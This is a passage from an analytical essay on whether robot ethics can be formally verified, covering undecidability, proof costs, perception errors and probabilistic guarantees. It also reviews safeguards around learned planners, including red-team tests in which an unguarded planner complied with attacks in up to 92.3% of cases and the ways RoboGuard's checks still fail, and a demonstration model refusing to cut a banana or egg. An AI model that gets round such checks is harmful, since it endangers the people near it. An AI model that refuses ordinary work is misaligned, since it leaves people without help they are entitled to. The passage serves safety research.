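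Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this solution because it requires the control program to allow everything harmless. Their theorem is therefore compatible with a control program that blocks all harmful programs and whose unavoidable errors consist only of blocking some harmless ones.

False alarms can be serious, though. If the robot guard detained everyone whose software it hasn't approved, it would detain some innocent people. Englert and colleagues recommend requiring producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Under this rule, the engineer could write her switch software simply, prove that it never uses the closed track, and give the proof to the guard. The guard would then only have to check the proof, which always takes a finite number of steps.

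### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, also propose building systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. They pay particular attention to halting. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each input, so it always halts.

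An input of fixed length L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, and a computer could in principle check the network's output for every one. Melo and colleagues call this problem decidable but intractable. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than three thousand digits.

Their more practical suggestion is to check only the output the network actually produces. A "judge" function approves or rejects it, and the system replaces a rejected output with a default that the judge approves. On the ward, the default might be to call a nurse. This works only if the judge encodes the right standard and every situation has at least one acceptable output, which was not true for the hospital robot stuck between the fire exit and the treatment room.

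The guarantee can fail when an AI agent runs a language model repeatedly, because the judge's approval of each output doesn't establish that the agent will ever finish. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. The builders would need to choose that state carefully, since a robot that freezes while lifting a patient hasn't made her safe. Melo and colleagues also stress that halting makes a system easier to examine but doesn't align it with human values.

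Knowing that a program always halts does not always make its safety decidable. Englert and colleagues let the engineer promise that her software will always finish within a time proportional to the length of its input. She could still write a program that receives n signals, simulates the first n steps of some program B, and sends the trolley towards the workers if B has stopped by then. This program always finishes, but some input endangers the workers if and only if B eventually stops. Deciding whether such programs are safe would therefore require solving the halting problem, which is undecidable. Melo and colleagues' exhaustive check avoids this problem because it limits the length of the input as well as the running time.

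Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Checking that one fixed, finite system has a property is possible, though it can take an enormous amount of computation, but whether the property holds for all finite systems, whatever their size, is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a general AI needs the second kind of check because it could rewrite itself into any of these systems. A hospital that buys a robot with fixed hardware and software needs only the first kind.

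For self-modifying systems, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no general procedure can determine whether a safe program will still be safe after its next change, and concludes that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can have lasting certificates. But this conclusion again infers a claim about each system from a theorem about all of them. If a robot can rewrite its planner but not its gate, engineers can prove that every later version must still use the gate. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem may not apply when builders restrict the permitted changes, but counts the restriction as a loss of generality. That loss seems well worth accepting for a ward robot.

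### Expressive logics and slow proofs

A problem can be decidable and still take far too long to solve. In a logic with only "and", "or", "not" and "if", a computer can check whether a conclusion follows by trying every combination of true and false for the basic statements. With 60 basic statements, this would take about 37 years at a billion combinations a second. Modern programs usually find shortcuts, but nobody has a method that is fast in every case.

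First-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists", is undecidable. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the premises, but it may go on forever if the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, suppose the axioms include the claim that every moment has a later moment. A program trying to prove that giving a drug is permitted can derive a second moment from the first, a third from the second, and so on without end.

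The designers of ethical robots therefore have to trade expressive power against speed. For the intensive care example, Bringsjord and colleagues used a version of Horty's deontic logic that Murakami had shown to be decidable. They expected realistic codes to need richer logics. They would translate these into first-order logic to use existing provers, but acknowledged that proofs would then take longer to find. Double effect, for example, needs a richer logic because, as Govindarajulu and colleagues point out, it requires quantifiers to compare actions by their consequences.

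The published sketch of their prover, ShadowProver, assumes an ordinary first-order prover that returns "fail" whenever there is no proof. No program can do this for all of first-order logic. A working version needs a time limit, so "fail" may mean only that the prover ran out of time.

### When time runs out

A prover with a time limit may miss some proofs, but it remains sound. So under the restrictive default, stopping the search early can't make the robot do anything forbidden, as long as its fallback is permissible.

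The fallback also takes time. If a dose is due at eight and a nurse takes ten minutes to arrive, the robot has to stop searching and call the nurse by ten to eight.

Engineers can also run some of the proof searches in advance. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one, so a large computer could search overnight for proofs about common situations. The robot would then only have to confirm that the premises of a stored proof are true. This helps with routine doses but not with unforeseen emergencies, which also leave the least time for a new search.

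### Judging whole plans

The cost depends heavily on the ethical principle. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, defined several principles for sequences of actions:

- **Deontological:** a plan is permissible if none of its actions is bad in itself.
- **Do no harm:** any harm at the end of the plan would still be there whichever of the plan's actions the robot had skipped.
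- **Asimovian:** any harm at the end is harm that no alternative plan would have avoided.
- **Utilitarian:** no other plan leads to a better final situation.

Checking a plan against the do-no-harm principle requires considering what would happen if the robot skipped several actions at once, as well as one at a time. Suppose a robot's plan leaves two trolleys in a corridor, and either one is enough to block the fire exit. Skipping one action makes no difference, because the other trolley still blocks the exit. The exit is clear only if the robot skips both, so the plan caused the harm.

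The amount of work can be counted for a robot that has ten possible actions at every step. The table shows how many items a computer must examine to judge a single plan if it takes no shortcuts, counting only alternatives of the same length:

| Steps in the plan | Deontological: actions | Do no harm: versions of the plan | Utilitarian: alternative plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
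| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 20 | about 1 million | 100 billion billion |

For n steps, these numbers are n, 2ⁿ and 10ⁿ. At a billion items a second, the utilitarian comparison for 20 steps would take about 3,200 years.

A planner can often save work by comparing situations instead of plans, since fetching a blanket and then a glass of water leads to the same situation as fetching them in the other order. But Lindner and colleagues proved that the utilitarian problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. In the worst cases, the time needed by every known method grows exponentially. The time for the deontological check grows only in proportion to the length of the plan.

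The deontological check takes so little computation partly because the engineers have already labelled every action as good, neutral or bad. If an action's label depends on the circumstances, a person or program has to work it out before the check can run. A 2005 analysis that framed the problem differently found that both deontological and consequentialist evaluation took exponential time in the worst case.

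Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, surveyed problems from all the main families of ethical theory, found most of them intractable, and concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible". By a perfect machine, he means one that always satisfies its theory's ideal. Requiring only that a robot's actions be permissible is often less demanding, since a robot can prove that a dose is permitted without proving that nothing better is available.

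Act utilitarianism is an exception because it permits an action only if no alternative is better. The robot would have to prove this, so meeting the permissible-only condition takes as much computation as finding the best plan. Utilitarian overseers could instead choose ward rules that they expect to have good results and have the robot prove that it follows them. These proofs would take much less computation, but they would not show that each act is right according to the overseers' own theory.

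### Which guarantees survive

| Guarantee | Is it possible? |
|---|---|
| A test correctly sorts all robot programs into ethical and unethical | No |
| One particular program never breaks its formalised code | Often, if its builders design it for checking |
| The robot takes only actions with a proof of permission | Yes, if it always has a permissible fallback |
| The robot performs every obligatory action on time | Only if it can always identify the action and prove permission before the deadline |
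| The robot always chooses the plan with the best results | Only for small or specially structured problems |

The permissible-only condition is therefore much easier to guarantee than the obligation condition. If the prover stops too early, the robot still does only what is permissible, but it can easily miss a duty. To guarantee both conditions, engineers need a code simple enough that they can prove a limit on how long each decision takes. This is easier when the robot works in a smaller domain.

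Englert and colleagues feared that a government might misuse the halting problem to excuse its robots' war crimes as "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". They rightly call this a misreading. If a weapon can always hold its fire, its builders can make it do so whenever it has no proof that an attack is permissible, and no theorem about computation makes it necessary to let it shoot.

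## Recognising the situation and predicting consequences

A weapon that fires only when it has a proof that firing is permitted still needs a way to identify combatants. A camera measures pixel brightness and a microphone measures air pressure, but ethical codes mention neither. Other software has to turn these readings into symbols such as Combatant(x), Patient(x) or Consents(x), and the prover works only on the symbols. Drechsler and Plump's program, for instance, receives each action as six true-or-false entries, such as whether the action endangers human life.

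### The tower of cans

*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, a 2012 paper by the computer scientist Gordon Briggs, pointed out that the field had mostly worked on moral problems that somebody had already stated properly. A robot with a perfect ethical reasoner would still have to recognise the problem. To isolate this difficulty, Briggs imagined a robot with a trivial code, whose only rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. The robot is in a room with several towers, and the red one belongs to someone who is away.

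When the operator orders the robot to knock down a red tower of cans, it refuses. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and orders it to go straight. The robot drives into the tower because nobody gave it the rule that doing so knocks the tower down. The programmers can add that rule, but they will need another for a red tower hidden behind a green one, another for a tower that topples sideways into the red one, and many more if the robot can throw things.

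The operator can also lie. One version of the robot believes the operator's claim that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. A second version trusts its own sensors but believes the operator's claim that the owner has given the tower away. A third stops believing anyone who has given it an unethical order. This protects it from the liar's later claims, but it also stops believing honest people who gave such an order because they mixed up the towers. Briggs concludes that the robot has to work out what its operator believes and intends, which is much harder than applying its one rule.

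Adding rules about effects leads to the frame problem. In its broad form, this is the difficulty of working out which effects of an action matter without checking everything the action does and doesn't change. Briggs cites a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot called R1, which has to fetch its spare battery from a room containing a bomb. R1 pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. An improved robot tries to deduce the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes when the robot has only worked out that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot is still listing irrelevant consequences to ignore when its time runs out.

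A common remedy is to assume by default that everything stays as it was unless a rule changes it. A ward robot that moves a chair then doesn't have to prove that the patient's blood type hasn't changed. But the patient may have been relying on that chair for support on her way to the bathroom. If the engineers didn't think to write a rule for this, the default implies that she is as safe as before.

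### Valid proofs from false premises

Suppose two patients, Anna and Beth, have swapped beds so that Beth can be near the window. The robot identifies patients by bed number, and proves the following:

1. The person in bed 4 is Anna. (From the recogniser.)
2. Anna has a prescription for penicillin, and a dose is due now. (From the records.)
3. It is permissible to give a patient a prescribed drug when it is due, unless her records list an allergy to it. (From the code.)
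4. Anna's records list no allergies. (From the records.)
5. It is permissible to give the person in bed 4 penicillin.

The person in bed 4 is Beth, who is allergic to penicillin. The code forbids giving it to her, but every step of the proof is valid. Searching for a proof that the code forbids it wouldn't help either, because that search would also start from line 1.

A better recogniser makes such cases rarer. Suppose it identifies patients by their faces and is wrong once in 1,000 encounters. Over 10,000 encounters, the expected number of errors is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the robot acts each time, it will have 10,000 correct proofs, about ten of which start from a false premise. Some of those errors will be harmless, for example because the two patients it confused need the same drug. But if the errors are independent, the chance of making no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

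Engineers can make the robot more careful when its classifier's output is uncertain. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that adds a penalty for uncertainty, calculated as one minus the probability of the classifier's most probable answer. This helps when that probability is 60%, but if the classifier gives a wrong answer a probability of 99%, the uncertainty is only 0.01 and the filter will hardly react.

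Rare emergencies are especially difficult. Suppose the code forbids the robot to enter an occupied bathroom without consent unless the person inside has collapsed. One visit in 10,000 involves a collapse. A sound detector reports 99% of collapses, and also wrongly reports a collapse on one in 1,000 ordinary visits. In a million visits, this gives roughly:

| | Collapse | No collapse |
|---|---|---|
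| Detector reports a collapse | 99 | 1,000 |
| Detector reports nothing | 1 | 998,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 reports, or 9%, are true. In the other 1,000 cases, the robot enters with a valid proof that it is allowed to, and finds someone who is fine.

Suppose the engineers made the detector stricter, so that it wrongly reported a collapse in only one in 100,000 ordinary visits but caught only 80% of real collapses. There would be about 10 needless intrusions instead of 1,000, and 20 missed collapses instead of one. Choosing between these settings is an ethical decision, but the formalised code is the same in both cases, so people who review only the code won't see that decision. Having the robot knock and wait a few seconds for an answer would probably work better than either setting.

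### Predicates that contain a moral judgement

A nurse can check the collapse detector by opening the door. A manipulation detector is harder to check, because people may agree on everything the robot said and did and still disagree about whether it manipulated someone. The predicate "manipulates" contains a moral judgement, unlike a descriptive predicate such as "weighs 62 kilograms". "Consents" is partly both, because whether a patient said yes is a matter of fact, but deciding whether she understood enough and was free enough to refuse takes judgement.

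*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls "harm" a vague predicate, because people sometimes dispute whether someone has been harmed. Suppose a robot truthfully tells a patient about a bad diagnosis before she has asked. If the code forbids harming patients, the proof needs a premise about whether telling her harms her. Once another component supplies that premise, the prover has little left to do. The overseers may have approved the rule "never harm a patient", but the standard the robot applies is in the component that labels actions as harmful.

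Drechsler and Plump's privacy property shows how easily this can happen. Their table describes the property as avoiding "unjustified disclosure of private information". In one of their examples, disclosing confidential information prevents serious harm. The program counts the disclosure as a privacy violation, at priority 40, and accepts it because avoiding serious harm has priority 90. But if preventing serious harm justifies the disclosure, it doesn't violate privacy by the table's description. Someone would have to decide whether the disclosure was justified before the program could compare the priorities, even though the comparison was meant to determine that. Their program avoids the problem by recording only whether an action discloses private information.

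Engineers can often replace a moral word with descriptive conditions. For example, they could define an assistant as manipulating a user if it states something it believes to be false or conceals an option the user asked about. Overseers can then read and debate the definition. However, an assistant that avoids both behaviours could still repeat a true and frightening story every hour until the user gives in. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that such proxies may match people's judgements in normal situations but diverge from them when a system optimises for the proxy.

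Training a classifier on examples still requires a moral choice. Charisi and colleagues observe that somebody has to choose which features of the data a learning system uses. A system that classifies actions by their consequences, without using the agent's motives, already has much of a moral theory built in.

### Predicting what an action will do

A robot may be wrong about what happens next even with a perfect description of the present. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict the effects of actions, describes a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. The robot loses track of the obstacle, so its model predicts a clear path and its planner chooses it. By the time the robot detects the obstacle, it may be too late to stop.

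Errors also accumulate when a model predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Planning makes this worse, since a planner searches for actions with good predicted results and therefore tends to find those whose results the model overestimates. Suppose each of 20 available plans would break a rule, and a simulator has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each one. If its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one, and so gives the robot a false premise, is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

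Some learned models predict future camera images. A generated video of a patient getting out of bed may look realistic but show her foot ten centimetres from where it will be. Sifakis notes that plausible predictions may not be precise enough for safe decisions, and thinks that robots will still need structured knowledge of their physical and social surroundings. Other models predict only what matters for a task, and Wang and colleagues warn that these may leave out facts that matter for safety.

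People are harder to predict than objects because they make choices, partly in response to the robot. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that a world model could list possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and that the verifier should check all of them. As with a shield's safe set, a very broad list may leave the robot hardly able to move, but the proof doesn't cover any behaviour left off the list.

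Every simulation also covers only a limited period. A robot that simulates ten minutes ahead may correctly predict that a sedative at five in the morning will calm a restless patient, but miss that she will get up for breakfast at seven, still drowsy, and fall. The consequence engine in the hole experiment had the same weakness, because it simulated only one action ahead. Simulating further ahead reduces this problem but gives errors more time to accumulate.

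How much all this matters depends on the code:

| Rule | What the robot has to predict |
|---|---|
| Do not say what you believe to be false | Almost nothing |
| Do not enter a room without consent | Where its next movement will take it |
| Do not knock anyone over | How everyone nearby will move in the next few seconds |
| Choose the action with the best results for everyone | All the effects of every option, however distant |

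Duty-based codes generally depend less on prediction than consequence-based ones, but most still need it. The robot with the soda cans had a simple prohibition and broke it because it couldn't predict the effect of going straight. Duty-based codes also depend heavily on recognition. A single error about who is in bed 4 or whether she has consented can make a robot treat a forbidden act as permitted. A consequence-based code can tolerate errors that don't change which option ranks best. If a fire is spreading, a robot can work out that evacuating the ward is better than waiting, even if it can't predict exactly how many people each option would save.

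### Guarantees with probabilities

Engineers can include these errors in the model and prove a limit on how often violations will happen. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) starts from tables of how often a recogniser mistakes one situation for another. Combining such a table with models of the controller and the machine's movements gives a model of the whole system that assigns a probability to each step. A model checker can then calculate the probability of a violation.

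The method uses a separate table for each set of conditions because an average over all conditions can understate the error rate in some of them. Suppose a recogniser misses a person one time in 1,000 by day and one time in 50 at night, and 90% of the test pictures are from daytime. Its average error rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029. A robot that works at night will miss people about seven times as often as this average suggests.

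The calculated probability bounds the real one only if the model allows for everything the real system might do. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) criticises some earlier methods for simply assuming this. If the calculated probability of a violation is 2% but the model's error rates are wrong, the true probability could be 3% or 60%, and we can't tell which from the proof.

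*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) separately estimates how likely the model is to be right. The method first proves an upper limit on the probability of a violation if the model is right, then uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the model fits there. Suppose the limit is 2% and the probability of a fit is 90%. Even if the robot always violates the code when the model doesn't fit, the overall chance of a violation is at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 11.8%. This figure leaves out a further allowance for having built the model from limited data. In tests on two simulated tasks, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

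Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to limit future ones to a range with a stated probability, without a detailed model of how people behave. Suppose engineers record 99 people walking through a ward and measure how far each one strays from the path the robot predicted. They sort the distances and take the 95th smallest, which is 1.2 metres. The next person will then stay within 1.2 metres of the predicted path with a probability of at least 95%, provided that she is, statistically, another member of the same group. If the robot keeps out of that zone, it has at least a 95% chance of not hitting her.

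Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, say that such guarantees "collapse" when the environment changes. For example, the next 99 people might be visitors in a hurry. Rahaman and Deshmukh propose measuring something that indicates the change, such as traffic density, and generating artificial data to match. This works only if the measured quantity captures the change and the artificial data are realistic.

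The robot itself can also cause the change. If the engineers use the 1.2 metres to let it drive faster, people may jump aside, and the old records would no longer describe them. New records would give a different distance, which would change how the robot drives and, in turn, how people walk. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

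Changing a robot's behaviour can change how people move around it, which can invalidate a safety guarantee based on earlier data. Engineers can solve this by starting with a very cautious distance and changing the robot's behaviour in stages. Before each change, they calculate how far it could shift a person's path. If the shift could be 0.3 metres, they add that to a safety margin of 1.2 metres, so the robot keeps 1.5 metres away, and they collect new data before the next change. The calculation requires a known limit on how strongly people react to the robot, and an excited child might exceed a limit based on adults. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with the same problem among several interacting agents, where updating the safety margins can change the agents' behaviour and so invalidate the guarantee.

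*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes handling uncertainty about the model by having the system consult many theories of how the world works. If three plausible theories put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.1%, 0.5% and 4%, the system uses the highest, 4%, and rejects the action if that is above the permitted limit. This is safe if one of the theories is true. If all three leave out the patient's allergy, even the highest estimate may be far too low.

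### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, says that a world model should cover every relevant effect and err on the side of caution where feasible. The paper grades world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A level 1 model is an opaque trained simulator. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4 it comes with a proof that it agrees with the laws of physics. One system can mix levels, for example with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

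Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the dangers that matter most. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Its main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs would not make the spacecraft fail, but they had no proof that it would land. The essay cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. It adds that simulating a human body would need measurements that nobody can yet make.

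One commenter objected that the essay attacks a stronger claim than Dalrymple and his co-authors make, because they also propose narrow guarantees. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. The objection is a good one for the synthesiser, but the household robot they sketch is much more ambitious. Its specification includes ensuring that no harm comes to humans, yet its world model, which covers the layout of homes, household tasks and constraints on the robot, doesn't mention the people who live there.

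A simpler objection, from a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is that someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model still has the problem of showing that the model matches reality, and has only "moved it around a bit". Dalrymple and his co-authors anticipated this objection. They argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is an advantage because a hospital can only test an assumption that someone has stated, such as that a recogniser misses one person in 1,000.

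They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true of the very powerful systems that worry them most, but it is less reassuring about ward robots, which can hurt people through clumsiness.

Their third reply is that the guarantee can include doubt about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a behaviour provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and one step per second, this lower bound is 90% after 100 seconds and 37% after 1,000. Keeping it at 99% over an eight-hour shift would require an ε of about one in 2.9 million. The robot may do better than the bound, since many errors are harmless, but the formula can't guarantee that.

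Dalrymple went on to lead *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees in physical systems as well as software. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI was advancing faster than expected, so the programme would focus on general tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

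ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to any failure of world models. But success in cybersecurity would be weak evidence that anyone can model a hospital ward, because much of a program's environment is other programs. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's updated plan, mentions robots in human environments only in a list of possible applications.

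Ammann also wants run-time monitors that compare new observations with the world model. Such a monitor might not catch the mistake about Anna and Beth, because the model predicts a woman in bed 4 and there is one.

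## Robots controlled by learned models

In all the designs described so far, the ethical code is an identifiable part of the system, such as a list of constraints, a table of priorities or a set of axioms. The newest general-purpose robots often have no such part. A neural network, a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, turns their camera images and instructions into movement.

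### From an instruction to a movement

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that many humanoid robots use two models. One plans the task, and the other, a vision-language-action model, turns the plan into low-level commands. In Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, a person asks a humanoid to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. Roughly, this happens:

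1. The planning model receives the instruction and the camera images and works out the steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can.
2. It passes the first step to the vision-language-action model.
3. That model converts the images and the words into numbers, runs them through its network, and outputs motor commands for the next moment.
4. The cameras take new images and the third stage repeats, until the planning model detects that the step is complete or has failed.
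5. The planning model passes on the next step, or tries the failed one again.

Engineers typically train the second model on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. They adjust its parameters until its commands resemble the ones people gave. The version that runs on the robot's own computer can adapt to a new two-armed body, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

A robot can learn to hold a full watering can upright because training on demonstrations shapes its parameters that way, without anyone having to write a rule for it. According to Sifakis, the behaviour of such systems emerges from millions of interacting parameters and not from explicit rules. No single parameter means "do not enter without consent", so a prover has no formalised code to start from.

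Engineers can add a prohibition to the robot's instructions, but it is then one more input to the network. They usually have to run the network to find out what the addition changes, whereas logic determines what follows from a prohibition added to a set of axioms.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in November 2026. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives some of its success rates. The model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, a task the earlier model had never managed. It took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75% of attempts, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. Robots controlled by such models can do many more kinds of task than the robots in the verification experiments, but they still often fail at some.

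### Constitutions in plain English

A robot constitution is a set of rules in ordinary language that engineers put in front of each request to a model. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models at Google DeepMind write such rules from pictures of everyday scenes:

1. They took a harmless image of a home or office from videos recorded by robots and people.
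2. A language model that can read images suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it.
3. The language model invented contexts for the new image, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each context. Grasping the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the table.
4. It also wrote rules against the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

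A merging program then kept each rule only if it added something new and caused no ethical conflict with the rules already chosen. Next, a model looked for a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result, amended the rule, and repeated the process. For example, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

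Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark. In each test, a model receives a situation and an instruction and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. The answer counts as correct if it matches human judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable. They repeated the tests with a model they had made hostile, to measure how well the constitution worked without the model's own good judgement.

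| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal model | Hostile model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's main result is the 84.3% in the last row. Most of the improvement comes from the hostile model. With a normal model, the best of these constitutions is only about four percentage points better than none, and that comparison is rough because the researchers asked the model without a constitution whether the instruction was undesirable.

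The constitution with the highest average is about as long as a short novel. Overseers can read and edit a constitution in English, which is one of its main advantages, but few hospital committees would carefully read one that long. The 32-rule version is 24 times shorter, and its average is two points lower.

### What a good score does and does not guarantee

The benchmark measures how well a model classifies instructions, but a robot could classify an instruction correctly and still carry it out badly. In a live demonstration, the model also misapplied its rules. It objected to cutting a banana, which it classed as fragile, and an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues accept that the objection to cutting the egg is a matter of moral disagreement and not simply an error.

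A constitution written in English doesn't have to be translated into logic, a step where a programmer can make a mistake. But the model has to interpret the English every time it uses a rule. One of the generated rules requires the robot to avoid actions that could cause "harm, distress, or confusion to humans". If a nurse asks the robot to pass her a syringe for a painful injection, the model has to work out whether the rule applies, and it may give a different answer if she words the request differently. A faulty formula at least gives the same result each time, so a reviewer who finds the fault can correct it once.

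The 87.7% score is evidence that the model often applies the rules as people would, but it doesn't establish that any particular action is permissible. It also isn't the proportion of a ward robot's actions that would be acceptable, because the researchers chose many of the test cases for being dangerous or difficult. A robot that mostly carries blankets might do much better, or much worse if its ward has problems that the test cases don't include. Sermanet and colleagues say that no constitution can guarantee the intended outcome, and that theirs are "not intended for deployments requiring safety guarantees".

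*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the earlier tests. Given written scenarios based on hospital injury reports, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of them on average. The best score for predicting how an action would change the risk was only 74%. Two of the three models scored 27 and 40 percentage points lower on videos than on text.

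Another part of the test gave models a picture and an explicit rule. For instance, a model is told that a robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and must point to the objects the robot may lift. Models broke such rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The weight rule is as clear as a formula, so much of the difficulty probably comes from judging weights from a picture. A prover would have the same problem, because it would need a recogniser to supply each object's weight.

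Newer models have replaced all three. Parada describes the planning model from July 2026 as Google DeepMind's safest robotics model so far at following such constraints, and introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests whether the planning model refuses unsafe requests to use its tools, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Asking for help corresponds to the logic-based robot's consultation with its overseers, but the trigger is a learned estimate of uncertainty rather than a failed proof.

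### A formal checker around a learned planner

Engineers can leave the planner as it is and check its plans, as Arkin's governor and the shields for reinforcement learning do. But those checkers need formal rules for a known environment, while a robot with a language model may receive any request in any building. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues designed RoboGuard to address this problem (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). It uses a second language model to write the formal rules as the robot works.

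The designers first write general rules in English. The experiments used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. As the robot moves, it builds a map that lists places, the objects and people in them, and the routes between them. The second model takes the rules, the map and a list of the robot's possible actions, and writes constraints in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". This model never receives the user's requests, so they can't lead it to write weaker constraints.

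Suppose the privacy rule means that a ward robot must not enter bay 2 before asking the nurse. The second model might write:

¬goto(bay_2) 𝒰 ask(nurse)

In English, the robot does not go to bay 2 until it asks the nurse. A program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the proposed plan one action at a time and changes state according to fixed rules:

| Current state | Next action in the plan | New state |
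|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Ask the nurse | Asked |
| Not asked | Go to bay 2 | Violated |
| Not asked | Anything else | Not asked |
| Asked | Anything | Asked |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

A plan passes if the automaton finishes in "Asked", as it does when the robot asks the nurse first. If the planner instead outputs a plan to go to the corridor, then to bay 2, and then ask the nurse, the automaton finishes in "Violated" and RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies the constraints.

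But this formula mistakenly rejects a plan to fetch a cup from the kitchen. The plan doesn't involve bay 2, but it fails because it finishes in "Not asked". In standard temporal logic, "p until q" requires q to happen at some point, so the formula makes the robot ask the nurse even when it isn't going to bay 2. A weaker version of "until", which also accepts plans that finish in "Not asked", would express the rule correctly. The checker can't detect the mistake because it has only the formula.

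Ravichandran and colleagues prove that, whatever the planner proposes, the checking stage always produces a safe plan, meaning one that satisfies the generated constraints. This removes the need to trust the planner, but people must still trust the map, the second language model, the checking program and the machinery that carries out the plan. The designers call the second model the "root of trust" for this reason. It formalises the code afresh for each situation, so no person reviews the formulas before the robot uses them.

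When people tried to provoke dangerous behaviour in simulation, the unprotected planner complied in up to 92.3% of cases. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% against the best-informed attackers, and the robot still completed all its harmless tasks. The remaining failures occurred where the second model had left out a constraint, for example because it failed to identify a hammer as a possible weapon. In one set of tests, removing the second model's step-by-step reasoning raised the failure rate from 4.3% to 12.8%.

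All three rules are prohibitions, so the theorem gives something like the permissible-only condition. It doesn't ensure that a patient gets her painkiller, though the designers could add duties with deadlines. RoboGuard also checks plans, not the movements within each step. On a humanoid, "hand her the cup" could pass the check, and the vision-language-action model could then spill hot tea on her. Engineers would need a second checker, closer to the motors, for speed, force and distance.

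### What clean tests can support

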